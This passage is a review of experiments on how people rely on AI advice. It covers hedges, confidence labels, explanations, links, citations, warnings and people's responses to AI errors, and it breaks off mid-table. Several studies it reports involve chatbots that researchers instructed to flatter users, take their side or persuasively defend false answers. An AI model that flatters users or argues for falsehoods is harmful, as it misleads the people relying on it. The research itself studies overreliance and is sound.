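Chatbots can also express doubt in words. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 American crowdworkers eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Participants could use any resources they liked, and three of the four groups also saw answers that Microsoft's Copilot had produced in 2023, four of them right and four wrong.

In two groups, a random half of the answers began with a hedge. One group saw first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", and the other saw impersonal ones such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

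| Group | Gave the same answer as the AI | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |

Only first-person hedges significantly lowered participants' agreement with the AI and raised their accuracy compared with no hedges. But the two hedged groups did not differ significantly from each other on either measure, so this doesn't establish that first-person wording works better than impersonal wording. Stated trust did differ between them, with people who saw first-person hedges less willing to use the system in future (2.91 out of 5) than those who saw impersonal hedges (3.36) or none (3.25).

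People without AI did best, probably because almost all of them searched the web. They reported using their own search for 93% of questions, compared with 19% for people who saw the AI's answers without hedges.

The hedges appeared on right and wrong answers alike, so they carried no information about accuracy. In an exploratory analysis, Kim and colleagues also compared hedged with unhedged answers within each group. The table shows how often participants answered correctly.

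| | AI right, no hedge | AI right, hedge | AI wrong, no hedge | AI wrong, hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-person hedges | 92.2% | 89.2% | 43.6% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal hedges | 94.8% | 83.1% | 32.8% | 48.0% |

Both kinds of hedge made people reject some right answers, but they raised accuracy more when the AI was wrong. Since the AI was wrong half the time, they raised accuracy overall. First-person hedges lowered accuracy by 3.0 points when the AI was right and raised it by 8.4 when it was wrong, so adding them at random would help only if the AI were right less than about 74% of the time (8.4/11.4). For impersonal hedges, the threshold is about 57% (15.2/26.9). Both thresholds are rough, because each comes from fewer than 100 people. Hedges that appeared mainly on wrong answers would still help if the AI were much more accurate.

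First-person hedges may have looked better overall because seeing them on some answers made people more careful with the others. In the same table, when the AI was wrong and did not hedge, people in the first-person group were right 43.6% of the time, compared with 33.0% in the group that never saw hedges. People who saw impersonal hedges did no better on these questions (32.8%) than the group that saw none.

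### When the signal misleads

An AI's confidence is well calibrated if it matches how often the AI is right, so answers given with 80% confidence should be right about 80% of the time. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when confidence and accuracy don't match. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five options each. Participants answered alone, saw advice from a simulated AI labeled as high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their answer. The AI was right on half the puzzles.

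On eight puzzles, the AI's confidence label was high when its advice was right and low when it was wrong. On seven, the label was reversed, and on the other five it was medium. The advice raised people's accuracy by 20 percentage points when the label was accurate (95% interval 18 to 23) and by only 2 points when it was reversed (0 to 4).

Among people whose first answer was wrong, most switched to right advice when it had a high-confidence label, but most kept their own answer when such advice had a low-confidence label. High-confidence labels also made wrong advice more persuasive, though people who had started with the right answer still kept it more often than not. Participants rated high-confidence advice as more useful.

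The experiment had no group that saw advice without labels, so it can't show whether even the well-calibrated labels were better than none. The labels were either exactly right or exactly backwards, whereas a real model's confidence is usually somewhere in between. Everyone saw the same puzzles in the same order, so part of the difference may come from the puzzles.

Real models have often been overconfident. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), a paper on how models communicate risk, cites a 2023 study in which models' stated confidence averaged 94% however good their explanations were. Users can't use such a number to decide which answers to check.

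Warning people that an AI's confidence scores are unreliable may not help them make better decisions. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), such warnings helped participants understand the problem but lowered their trust in the AI, so they rejected correct advice more often, and their decisions did not improve.

More detailed signals haven't clearly helped either. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight medical questions like those of Kim and colleagues, with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were again correct. One group saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, another saw a score for each step of the reasoning, and a third saw uncertainty as shading on individual words. A fourth group saw no uncertainty information.

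| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed when AI right | Agreed when AI wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| Whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| Each reasoning step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Individual words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

None of the signals significantly changed accuracy. Shading individual words made people agree with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. Scores for each reasoning step made people check less, and they opened a link for 32% of answers, down from 56%. One participant in that group saw no need to check because the AI seemed to have summarised all the key information.

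The word shading used the same kind of probability as the red and green highlights that helped a great deal in the SUV experiment. One likely reason the results differed is that Spatharioti and colleagues coloured only the measurements and arranged for the doubtful ones to appear where errors were likely, while Villavicencio and colleagues used the model's uncertainty without adjusting it. A model may give a word a low probability only because it could have phrased the sentence differently, so a low probability can be weak evidence that the sentence is false.

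With 48 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit, even one as large as the 9 points from first-person hedges. The researchers planned it to detect a doubling of the odds, such as a rise in accuracy from 66% to 79%.

### Larger trials of labels and warnings

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), the largest trial of confidence signals, showed 5,151 people chatbot answers about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Some people saw confidence expressed as labels, percentages or wording, others saw information about sources, and a comparison group saw neither. These indicators slightly changed how accurate and trustworthy people thought the answer was, but the effects disappeared once people learned whether the answer was correct. The trial did not measure whether people followed the AI.

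That is to be expected, since a label marking an answer as probably right adds little for someone who already knows. The results do not show whether the indicators would have changed what people did, or whether any drop in reliance would have extended to correct answers.

Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight chatbot users, who disagreed about what "confidence" meant. Some took a percentage as the probability that the answer was correct, some as the share of the answer that was correct, and some as how closely the answer followed its source. One assumed that high confidence meant the AI had already double-checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to.

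Many chatbots instead carry a general warning that they can make mistakes. The same notice appears beside every answer, so users can't use it to decide which ones to doubt. In two experiments in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025), participants planned events and could see such a notice. Those who took the AI's advice still tended to miss a key step that the researchers had deleted from its plans. The researchers did not randomise whether participants saw the notice, so its effect is unknown.

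*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment that randomised warnings among 2,610 people. Participants discussed a real personal conflict with a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had told to take their side. One group saw no label, and the others saw one of three banners. The first said only that the chatbot was AI. The second added that it might agree with them when they were wrong, and the third further added that such agreement had been shown to harm relationships and well-being.

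The plain AI label had no detectable effect. The two stronger warnings lowered stated trust in the chatbot's morals by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations and its perceived objectivity by 0.11. The warnings did not significantly change how right people felt they were in the conflict or how willing they were to repair the relationship. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change how people see a flattering AI without reducing its influence.

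The evidence for the second half of that conclusion is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The warnings lowered people's sense of being right by 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, close to the statistically significant effect of 0.11 on objectivity. The researchers had decided in advance that an effect of 0.15 would be large enough to matter, and the 95% intervals for feeling right include reductions of up to 0.19 and 0.20. So the trial can't rule out a worthwhile effect on this measure. It gives firmer evidence that the strongest warning did not make people much more willing to repair the relationship, since the largest plausible gain was 0.09.

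These outcomes are judgments and intentions that people reported straight after the chat, not later behaviour. Because the chatbot always took the user's side, the trial also couldn't test whether warnings would make people reject good advice from a more balanced chatbot.

### An AI that sometimes withholds advice

An AI can also signal doubt by not answering. People then can't follow a wrong answer to that question, but they may treat the AI's other advice differently. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested this in a preregistered experiment on personal finance, with 455 people after exclusions.

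Participants made eight decisions, and each time they chose alone before seeing the AI's response. Researchers told one group that the AI would give advice only when it judged that its input would help, and on two decisions the AI displayed "No advice available." The comparison group received advice every time. Both groups received advice on the last two decisions, where the researchers measured how often people switched to the AI's recommendation.

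| | Always advises | Sometimes withholds advice |
|---|---|---|
| People who rated their financial skills highly (115) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else (340) | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The two effects differed by about 20 percentage points, a statistically significant interaction. The 5-point fall among everyone else was not significant on its own. Weighting the two groups by size gives an acceptance rate of about 64% with either AI, so on average the AI's silence did not change how often people accepted its remaining advice.

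Self-rated experts reported less mental effort when the AI sometimes withheld advice. Wolczynski and colleagues suggest that these participants tire of comparing the AI's advice with their own judgment, and that they get a break when it gives none. But in the researchers' analysis, reduced effort accounted for only about 2 of the roughly 15 percentage points by which acceptance increased.

Another possibility is that the AI that always gave advice put experts off. On the two decisions where the other AI was silent, this one recommended an equally good alternative even to people who had already chosen well. The researchers found no sign that more disagreement with the AI lowered acceptance, but they could check this only among the experts in the comparison group, who were a small part of the sample.

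The experiment measured behaviour, but it can't show overreliance, because the AI's advice was always good. Accepting more of it did no harm, and if less confident people did accept it less often, they were relying less on right answers. The AI also stayed silent at random, whereas a real system would ideally stay silent when it was likely to be wrong. Its remaining advice would then be more reliable, and people would have good reason to accept it more often. Participants whose AI was sometimes silent had been told that it chose when to speak, but on average they accepted its advice no more often than people whose AI always spoke.

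## Explanations, citations and links

Explanations and links, unlike confidence signals, give users material for judging an answer themselves. In the main experiment on the subject, explanations made people agree more with an AI whether it was right or wrong. Links reduced agreement with wrong answers, but most people never opened one. Links also make answers look more trustworthy, so researchers who ask people about trust can reach the opposite conclusion about links from researchers who record which answers people adopt.

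### Two predictions about explanations

An explanation can expose a mistake in a chatbot's advice. If a chatbot says that a £10,000 loan at 5% costs £700 in interest in the first year, a borrower may accept the figure. If it adds that 5% of £10,000 is £700, the borrower can see the mistake. Fok and Weld similarly argue that explanations help when they let people verify the advice.

But a fluent explanation might also make any answer more convincing, right or wrong. Explanations of factual claims often consist of further claims that the reader can't check either. They also may not describe how the model arrived at its answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) watched 16 people use ChatGPT. Nine of them thought its explanations were at least partly faithful to how it had worked.

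### Trivia questions with and without reasons

Kim, who also led the experiment on "I'm not sure" hedges, then tested both predictions with her colleagues in a preregistered experiment with 308 American adults. Participants answered eight difficult two-option questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. For each question, they saw an answer attributed to a fictitious AI called Theta. The researchers had prepared these answers with ChatGPT and the AI search engine Perplexity.

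The answers varied in whether they were correct, included a one-paragraph explanation, and included three links. Every participant saw each of the eight combinations once, on randomly assigned questions. Participants could open the links but were asked not to search the web.

| | Answer only | With explanation | With links | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed when Theta was right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
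| Agreed when Theta was wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Correct overall | 44.5% | 47.7% | 52.6% | 51.5% |

Averaged over answers with and without links, an explanation raised agreement by about 9 points when Theta was right and 7 points when it was wrong (95% interval for the second figure: roughly 2 to 11). So explanations did very little to help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Without links, participants rated how well Theta justified its answer at 5.5 out of 7, whether the answer was right or wrong.

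Links raised agreement with right answers by about 4 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by about 8. The increase could be due to chance, but the difference between the two changes is statistically significant.

Much of the 78.2% agreement with bare wrong answers probably reflects hard questions rather than overreliance. Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly, so most participants would probably have picked the wrong option without any AI. This also explains why people agreed with Theta more often when it was wrong. The experiment had no group without AI, so it can't show how many errors the advice caused.

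Explanations increased overreliance but didn't reduce accuracy overall. Adding an explanation to a bare answer raised accuracy from 44.5% to 47.7%, because it helped more when Theta was right than it hurt when Theta was wrong. Adding one to an answer with links lowered accuracy slightly, but only because Theta was wrong half the time. At the rates in the table, the explanation would help whenever the AI was right more than about 57% of the time. With an AI that was right 95% of the time, it would raise accuracy from 71% to 77%, assuming people would respond to a more accurate AI in the same way.

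### Who opened the links

Participants opened at least one link for 26% of the answers that included links, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened any. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. The links were real and mostly accurate, so they often contradicted Theta's wrong answers. But people chose whether to open them, and those who did may have been more careful in other ways.

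Opening links may not account for the whole benefit. If links helped only in the quarter of trials in which people opened them, they must have raised accuracy in those trials by about 32 points, from 5% to 37%. It seems unlikely that people who opened links would have been right only 5% of the time without them. Seeing links may have made some people more careful even if they didn't open them. The overall benefit is also uncertain (roughly 3 to 13 points), so the low 5% figure could be due to chance.

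Explanations may also discourage checking. People opened links for 28% of answers without an explanation and 24% of answers with one, a difference just short of statistical significance. Villavicencio and colleagues saw a larger drop when they put an uncertainty score beside each step of an AI's reasoning. When Theta was wrong and gave no links, adding an explanation also reduced the share of people who wanted to ask a follow-up question from 65% to 28%.

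Asking for more reasons didn't help much either. In the study with 16 people, participants answered three questions with ChatGPT, then tried again using prompts that asked it, for example, to explain step by step or say why it might be wrong. They changed their final answer in only 3 of 47 cases.

### Explanations that contradict themselves

Three of Theta's twelve explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but also gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would make Brazil's share about half.

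People agreed with 73% of the wrong answers that had no explanation, 83% of those with a consistent explanation and 70% of those with an explanation that contradicted itself. Contradictions therefore roughly cancelled the persuasive effect of explaining, though the researchers didn't randomise them. They occurred on three questions, which people may have found easier anyway.

Kim and colleagues suggest that software could detect contradictions and highlight them. Seven in 10 people still accepted an answer that its own explanation undermined.

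### Links and trust in AI search

A much larger experiment looks less favourable to links. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 American adults summaries written by Google's AI for nine searches, on subjects such as gun control and adult vaccines. They described the sample as representative. It matched the population fairly well on gender and ethnicity, but only 9% of participants were 65 or older, compared with 22% of American adults.

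Participants rated each summary from 1 to 7 on how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy it was. The researchers reversed the rating for bias and averaged all five into a single trust score. They had preregistered the study and randomly assigned participants to six groups, all of which read the same text.

| What people saw | Participants | Trust compared with the plain AI summary |
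|---|---|---|
| Plain AI summary | 814 | – |
| Summary with links | 785 | +0.09 |
| Summary with doubtful claims highlighted | 817 | −0.16 |
| Summary with other users' ratings | 857 | +0.02 |
| Summary after an introduction to AI search | 812 | −0.01 |
| Same text presented as an ordinary search result | 842 | +0.04 |

Links raised trust by 0.09 points, less than a tenth of a standard deviation. The main analysis treats each person's nine ratings as if they came from nine different people, which makes small effects look more certain than they are. As a check, Li and Aral reshuffled the group assignments 500 times and found that chance would produce an effect of this size about 3% of the time. So links probably raise trust, but the effect could be close to zero.

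The same check also weakens the paper's conclusion that people trust AI search less than ordinary search. Chance would produce that difference in trust about 27% of the time. There is stronger evidence that people were more willing to share the text when they thought it came from an ordinary search.

The introduction to AI search had no detectable effect on trust. It described how the technology works and its advantages and limitations, but gave no reasons for any particular answer. This result therefore doesn't conflict with the effect of explanations in the trivia experiment.

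Highlighting lowered trust, as in other experiments on signals of uncertainty. Some summaries had orange highlights on claims for which the researchers had found conflicting evidence, and others also had green highlights on well-supported claims. Trust was 0.34 points lower with orange alone. If the two versions appeared about equally often, using both colours barely changed trust. Li and Aral write that highlighting reduces trust whether the AI's confidence is high or low, but no participants saw green highlights alone.

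### Broken and invented links

Links increased trust even when they were wrong or invented. For seven of the nine searches, the researchers made a second version of the summary with a faulty link, and people trusted the two versions about equally (a difference of −0.02, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.05 to 0.01).

This is a weaker test than it sounds, because the researchers replaced only one link in each summary and left the others working. On five searches the replacement was broken, and on two it led to an irrelevant page. The experiment shows that people don't notice one bad link among several good ones, but it didn't test whether they would trust a summary whose links were all invented.

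Few people could have noticed the broken links, because adding links increased clicks by only about a third of a click per page.

### Why the two experiments seem to disagree

Most of the apparent conflict disappears once trust and reliance are distinguished. The trivia experiment measured both. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, adding links raised the rating of its justification from 2.8 to 3.9 out of 7 and made people more confident in their final answers, but it lowered agreement with Theta from 78% to 68%. If Kim and colleagues had collected only ratings, they would have concluded that links make wrong answers more convincing.

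Seeing a link and opening it can have opposite effects. A visible link suggests that somebody else supports the answer, whether the answer is right or wrong. Opening the link can reveal that the answer is wrong, but only if the source is right. Theta was wrong half the time and its sources were mostly accurate, so opening its links could reveal many errors. Li and Aral reported inaccuracies in only two of their nine summaries, so there were far fewer errors for readers to find by opening the links.

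### Citations to unrelated pages

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues invited 303 people to ask a chatbot any ten questions they liked and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Answers carried no citations, one or five. For some participants, the citations were web pages that matched the answer. For others, every citation was a page the system had found for another person's question.

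Ding and colleagues report that people trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, even when the citations were random. People trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. Random citations earned less trust than relevant ones, so at least some people noticed the mismatch. They could do so without opening a page, because the web address appeared when they held the mouse over the citation.

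Participants checked only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or about 10%, and they trusted those answers less than the ones they left unchecked. But participants chose which answers to check, and people who already doubt an answer are more likely to look up its source. That would produce the same pattern even if checking never changed anyone's mind. The researchers had predicted the pattern because they expected people to monitor what they don't trust.

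Both may have happened, especially with the random citations, where a check would reveal an irrelevant page. Researchers could separate the two by requiring people to check a random selection of answers.

### Reasons without an answer

If an explanation makes people accept the answer that comes with it, one remedy is to give the reasons without the answer. Bo and colleagues tried this in their 400-person experiment with logic questions and jars of beans. One group got the standard advice, an answer with reasons. Another got an argument that supported an option without naming it, a third got the standard advice with a reminder to verify it, and a fourth saw words highlighted in red or pink where the model's wording was uncertain.

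The table shows how often people switched to the AI's answer on the logic questions, counting only trials in which it differed from their own.

| | Standard advice | Reminder to verify | Highlighting | Reasons only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 66% | 71% | 52% | 58% |
| Followed wrong advice | 56% | 44% | 38% | 37% |

Giving only the reasons reduced how often people followed wrong answers by 19 percentage points, and highlighting reduced it by 18. People in both groups also followed correct advice less often. Those decreases weren't statistically significant, but groups of about 100 people are too small to rule out a substantial decrease.

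The reminder was the only change that significantly improved the ratio between following right advice and following wrong advice, which Bo and colleagues use to measure appropriate reliance. This is surprising because the reminder was the same sentence under every answer and didn't indicate which answers were wrong. The result may be due to chance, since testing three changes on two tasks gives at least six chances to find an effect, and the researchers didn't correct for this. If none of the changes worked, six independent tests would still produce at least one significant result about a quarter of the time. The reminder also didn't significantly improve the ratio on the bean task.

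The bean task also shows that withholding the answer can make people less likely to use helpful advice. The researchers removed the last step of the calculation, so participants had to finish it themselves to learn what the AI recommended. The share who moved at all towards helpful advice fell from 91% to 67%, seemingly because many people decided the advice wasn't worth the effort.

### Friendly chatbots and verification buttons

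An answer's tone can make it more persuasive without adding any reasons. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which 477 people asked an AI assistant a health question. The assistant always gave false information, such as the claim that ginger can work better than chemotherapy against cancer. People found the information more credible when the assistant wrote in a more conversational style.

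The researchers also varied how people could verify the answer. Some saw a small warning icon, some had to click a verification button before going on, some could click one if they wished, and some had no such option. The icon alone didn't lower trust, which fell only among people who clicked a button. Nearly half of the participants checked when they had the option.

As with citations, people who clicked an optional button may have been more sceptical to begin with. The group that had to click avoids this problem. Comparing that group with the group that had no button would show whether verification itself lowers trust, but McVerry doesn't report this comparison. Since every answer was false, the experiment also can't show whether the button would make people doubt true answers, or whether the conversational style would help people accept them.

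*The Decision to Verify* tested the effect of friendliness in a chatbot that was right half the time. The researchers gave 199 people six questions with four options each and randomly assigned them a neutral chatbot or a warm one, which opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. The warm style roughly doubled the odds that people agreed with a wrong answer. The researchers consider it a hidden cause of overreliance.

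But the warm style nearly doubled the odds of agreeing with right answers too. That estimate just missed statistical significance (p = 0.057, compared with 0.030 for wrong answers), but such a small gap in p-values is little reason to treat the two effects as different. The simplest explanation is that warmth makes people agree more in general. Warmth had no clear effect on accuracy, whether the chatbot was right or wrong.

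### A chatbot and web search together

People outside the laboratory can check a chatbot's answers against the web, and some researchers expect this to limit the damage from its errors. In the same experiment, each question page had a button that opened Google's search results, and a browser extension recorded which pages people visited. About 87% of participants looked something up or asked the chatbot a further question at least once.

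Overreliance persisted anyway, and visiting more ordinary web pages didn't predict higher accuracy. One likely reason is that the researchers picked questions on which online sources conflict and used the most common misleading answer in the search results as the chatbot's wrong answer. For example, one question asked when a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right. The chatbot's wrong answer was 2000, when Estonia gave internet access a legal basis. Many websites repeat that date, so someone who checked it could easily find support for the mistake. Theta's links, by contrast, tended to lead to accurate information.

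People who consulted other AI tools were more accurate on average. But a given person did no better on the questions where they used these tools more, so the difference may be due more to the kind of person who uses several AI tools than to the tools themselves. The sample may also be unusual, because most people who started the survey dropped out when they learned they had to install the extension.

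People almost never used the chatbot's own links, which made up only 1% of the ordinary web pages they visited. Whether people looked at other websites depended mainly on the person. Of the 199 participants, 82 did so for all six questions and 63 for none. Those who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look.

People didn't check more often when the chatbot was wrong, nor did they use the links more often in the trivia experiment when the answer was wrong. This limits how much checking can achieve when errors are rare. If an AI gets 95 of 100 answers right and someone checks 25 of them without knowing which are doubtful, they will catch at most one or two of the five errors.

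## Whether people stop relying on an AI after it errs

Checking may catch only a few of a chatbot's errors, but each error caught could make people more careful with its later answers. In four preregistered experiments by Jones and colleagues, people relied less on an AI after it had been wrong, but only if the researchers showed them the correct answers. Without this feedback, an advisor that had been wrong four times in a row persuaded people about as often as one that had always been right.

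The influence of an AI's error can last in several ways. People may return to the same chatbot, keep a false belief after someone has corrected it, or go on trusting AI in general. One can happen without the others. For example, someone may accept that a chatbot misled her about a loan and still ask it about her pension, or she may switch to another chatbot that is no better.

### Five conversations with one advisor

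In the first experiment, 123 American psychology students answered 30 two-option questions and rated their confidence in each answer. Half the questions were about physics and the rest about probability, logic and general facts. One question was whether the water in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone moves a rock from a floating canoe into the pool (it falls). The questions were hard enough that a separate group of 90 students got only 47% of them right, slightly worse than guessing.

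Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, GPT-4.5, which argued for an assigned answer. A random draw determined whether the advisor was right in all, two or none of the first four conversations. The conversations averaged 1.2 minutes and about six messages. After each one, participants answered the question again and learned the correct answer.

The researchers based the first four conversations on the two right and two wrong answers that the participant had been surest of, because people should notice errors most where they have firm views. The advisor agreed with the participant twice and disagreed twice, so an always-wrong advisor endorsed both wrong answers and argued against both right ones.

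The fifth conversation measured what people had learned. It was about a question the participant felt unsure of, which is why the chance baseline was 40%, and the advisor always argued against the participant's answer.

In the fifth conversation, the advisor was right for about half of the participants, regardless of its earlier record. The share of people who adopted its answer therefore shows how persuasive it was, but not how often people followed wrong answers.

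### With and without feedback

The second experiment, with 128 students, was the same except that nobody learned the correct answers. The table shows how often participants adopted the advisor's answer in the fifth conversation.

| Advisor's record | Feedback (Experiment 1) | No feedback (Experiment 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Half right | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

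With feedback, the always-wrong advisor was much less persuasive than the always-right one, though it still did better than chance. The 61% figure is based on only 36 people, so its 95% interval runs from roughly 45% to 75%.

Based on the published figures, when the always-wrong advisor argued for yet another wrong answer, an estimated three quarters of this group adopted it. The estimate comes from only about 20 people, but it suggests that the 61% does not overstate how often people followed wrong advice.

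These people had nevertheless learned something from the feedback. When the always-wrong advisor disagreed with them, it persuaded them 56% of the time in the first conversation but only 35% in the fourth. The rate rose again in the fifth, probably because they had no firm view on that question. Distrust of an advisor seems to help most when people already have an answer of their own.

Without feedback, the advisor's record made no visible difference. With groups this small, the always-right advisor could still have been up to about 15 points more persuasive than the always-wrong one. All three rates were also close to 90%, so a good record could not have raised them much.

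Participants in the second experiment noticed some of the errors. They rated how often the advisor had said incorrect things on a scale from 1 to 7, giving the always-wrong advisor 4.0 and the always-right one 3.0. In the first conversations of both experiments, advisors that disagreed with the participant persuaded them 84% of the time when the advisor was right and 57% when it was wrong. But people who had resisted a false claim were no more sceptical of the advisor later. Jones and colleagues suggest that they were sure enough to keep their own answer, but not sure enough to conclude that the advisor was unreliable.

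In older experiments, people had learned how good an advisor was without any feedback. Yaniv and Kleinberger had people estimate the dates of historical events, so they could recognize a bad advisor by implausible answers, such as dating the American constitution to 1450. Two-option questions don't provide that clue. Pescetelli and Yeung found that people come to trust advisors who confidently agree with them, which works well for people who are usually right. Agreement wasn't a useful clue in the new experiments, because everyone was wrong about half of the first four questions. Someone who asks a chatbot about a subject she knows well could probably learn more from its mistakes than these students could.

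### Talking people out of right answers

The third experiment, with 420 students, randomly assigned feedback within a single study and varied it on its own, whereas Shaw and Nave had combined it with pay. This time the last question was the one the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95 out of 100 on average, and the advisor always argued for the wrong answer. The results therefore show how often participants followed wrong advice, and chance would account for a rate of only about 3%.

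Half of the participants had no conversation. They saw a one-line hint in which "The LLM Assistant" stated the answer without giving reasons.

| | Conversation, always right before | Conversation, always wrong before | Hint, always right before | Hint, always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | 67% | 21% | 25% | 6% |
| No feedback | 38% | 48% | 19% | 16% |

In conversations, feedback changed the gap between the two advisors from −10 points to 46. The interval for this 56-point change is roughly 30 to 80, so feedback almost certainly had an effect, even though the groups were small. The −10-point gap could easily be due to chance, but it still supports the result of the second experiment, because the rates here were far enough below 100% for a good record to have raised them.

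With the always-wrong advisor, about 10 of some 50 people (21%) gave up a correct answer they had been almost certain of, on the advice of an AI they had just seen fail four times. Chance would predict one or two people, but the difference was not significant in the researchers' analysis.

Feedback protects people from an advisor that is usually wrong, but it can also make them more likely to follow a good advisor when it makes a rare error. Two thirds of the people who had seen the advisor prove right four times followed it when it was wrong, compared with 38% of those who had talked to an equally accurate advisor but received no feedback. The people who received feedback had good reason to trust the advisor, and their own certainty was unreliable, since 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

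Overall, conversations persuaded 42% of people and hints persuaded 17%. It is less clear whether conversation also helps an AI build trust. When people got feedback, a good record raised the share persuaded by 46 percentage points in conversation and 19 points for hints. But the planned analysis compared odds, and by that measure the two effects were similar. A simple explanation is that people learn which source tends to be right, whether or not it talks to them, and that conversation makes any answer more convincing.

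Conversation helped people spot false claims. In the first four rounds without feedback, an advisor that disagreed with the participant persuaded them 81% of the time when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. Hints that disagreed persuaded them 25% of the time when right and 32% when wrong. This result is more encouraging than that of the trivia experiment by Kim and colleagues, in which explanations barely helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. But in the present experiment, people held firm views on the questions and could challenge the advisor.

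### Human advisors

The fourth experiment compared AI with human advisors. The researchers recruited 386 American adults online, of whom 263 made decisions and 123 acted as advisors. The AI was now GPT-5, and everyone received feedback. The advisor was right in either all or half of the first four conversations. The last question was again one the participant felt sure about, but the advisor was right on it about half the time.

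| Advisor | Adopted its answer, always right before | Adopted its answer, half right before |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 90% (63 people) | 55% (77 people) |
| Human | 51% (70 people) | 45% (53 people) |

A perfect record clearly helped the AI but not the human advisors. People may forgive human errors more readily, but the human advisors may also have received little credit for correct answers they couldn't explain. They were other participants with no special knowledge, and on about half of the trials they had to argue against the answer they had originally given. Their typical message had 56 characters, compared with 237 for the AI.

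In the last conversation, people adopted 63% of the wrong answers from the AI and 33% of those from human advisors. The comparison would probably be different if the human advisors had been physics teachers.

When the AI disagreed with people in the first conversation, it persuaded 83% of them, compared with 50% for human advisors. After a perfect record, it persuaded 90%, which was not significantly higher than 83%, so Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI starts high and is lost rather than gained. But most of the answers in those first conversations were right, which made them easier to defend. The half-right AI, whose answers were a more even mix of right and wrong, persuaded 74% in its first conversations. The difference between that and the 90% after a perfect record was just significant, so trust may also have grown somewhat.

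Because the researchers planted the errors, the exact percentages are hard to apply to ordinary chatbots. A chatbot that is wrong 5% of the time, with independent errors, will give four wrong answers in a row about once in 160,000 sets of four. Real errors cluster on particular subjects, so such runs are more common than that, but the always-wrong advisor is still an extreme test.

In the third experiment, GPT-4.5 abandoned its position in about 8% of conversations, almost always when it had to defend a falsehood. An AI that did this rarely persuaded anyone. GPT-5 never abandoned its position, so newer models that follow instructions more strictly might mislead people more.

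The first three experiments used students at one university, and most groups across all four experiments had 35 to 65 people. Participants earned nothing for correct answers, so they had little reason to keep track of the advisor's mistakes. The large effect of feedback appeared in all three comparisons that could show it, so it is much better supported than any single percentage.

### How far an error should lower trust

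Whether people were wrong to follow the always-wrong advisor depends partly on how much they already knew about AI. A standard way to model this is to treat a person's starting belief as a number of imagined past successes and failures, then add what she observes. Suppose a student's experience with chatbots amounts to 9 right answers out of 10. After the advisor makes four errors, her count is 9 right out of 14, so she expects it to be right 64% of the time.

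On the last question of the first experiment, the average student was only slightly surer than a coin toss, with perhaps a 60% chance of being right by her own estimate. When she and the advisor disagree, the chance that the advisor is right is

(0.64 × 0.40) / (0.64 × 0.40 + 0.36 × 0.60) ≈ 54%.

So she has a slight reason to follow it even after four errors. A student who saw the advisor as a new system would have much less past experience to weigh against the errors, and should have stopped following it. The 61% could therefore include both sensible and careless people.

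Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) used this kind of model in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* to test how quickly people learn. They gave 240 Americans ten questions in each of three tasks, and people could answer each question themselves or let a simulated AI answer it. The AI was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel plans and 90% on questions about images. After each question, participants saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the AI would be right on the next one.

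Participants' estimates moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as their own starting beliefs implied they should. They were slow to learn from the AI's successes as well as its failures, so slow learning can lead people to rely too much on a bad AI and too little on a good one. The AI in this experiment gave no arguments, so people can be slow to learn even without a persuasive chatbot.

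*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) also found a mild response to errors. Its 577 participants watched an AI tool produce ten diagrams, of which one, three or five were wrong. They then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success.

| Errors seen in ten tries | Average bid | Break-even bid if the tool keeps its record |
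|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 3 | 24 cents | 35 cents |
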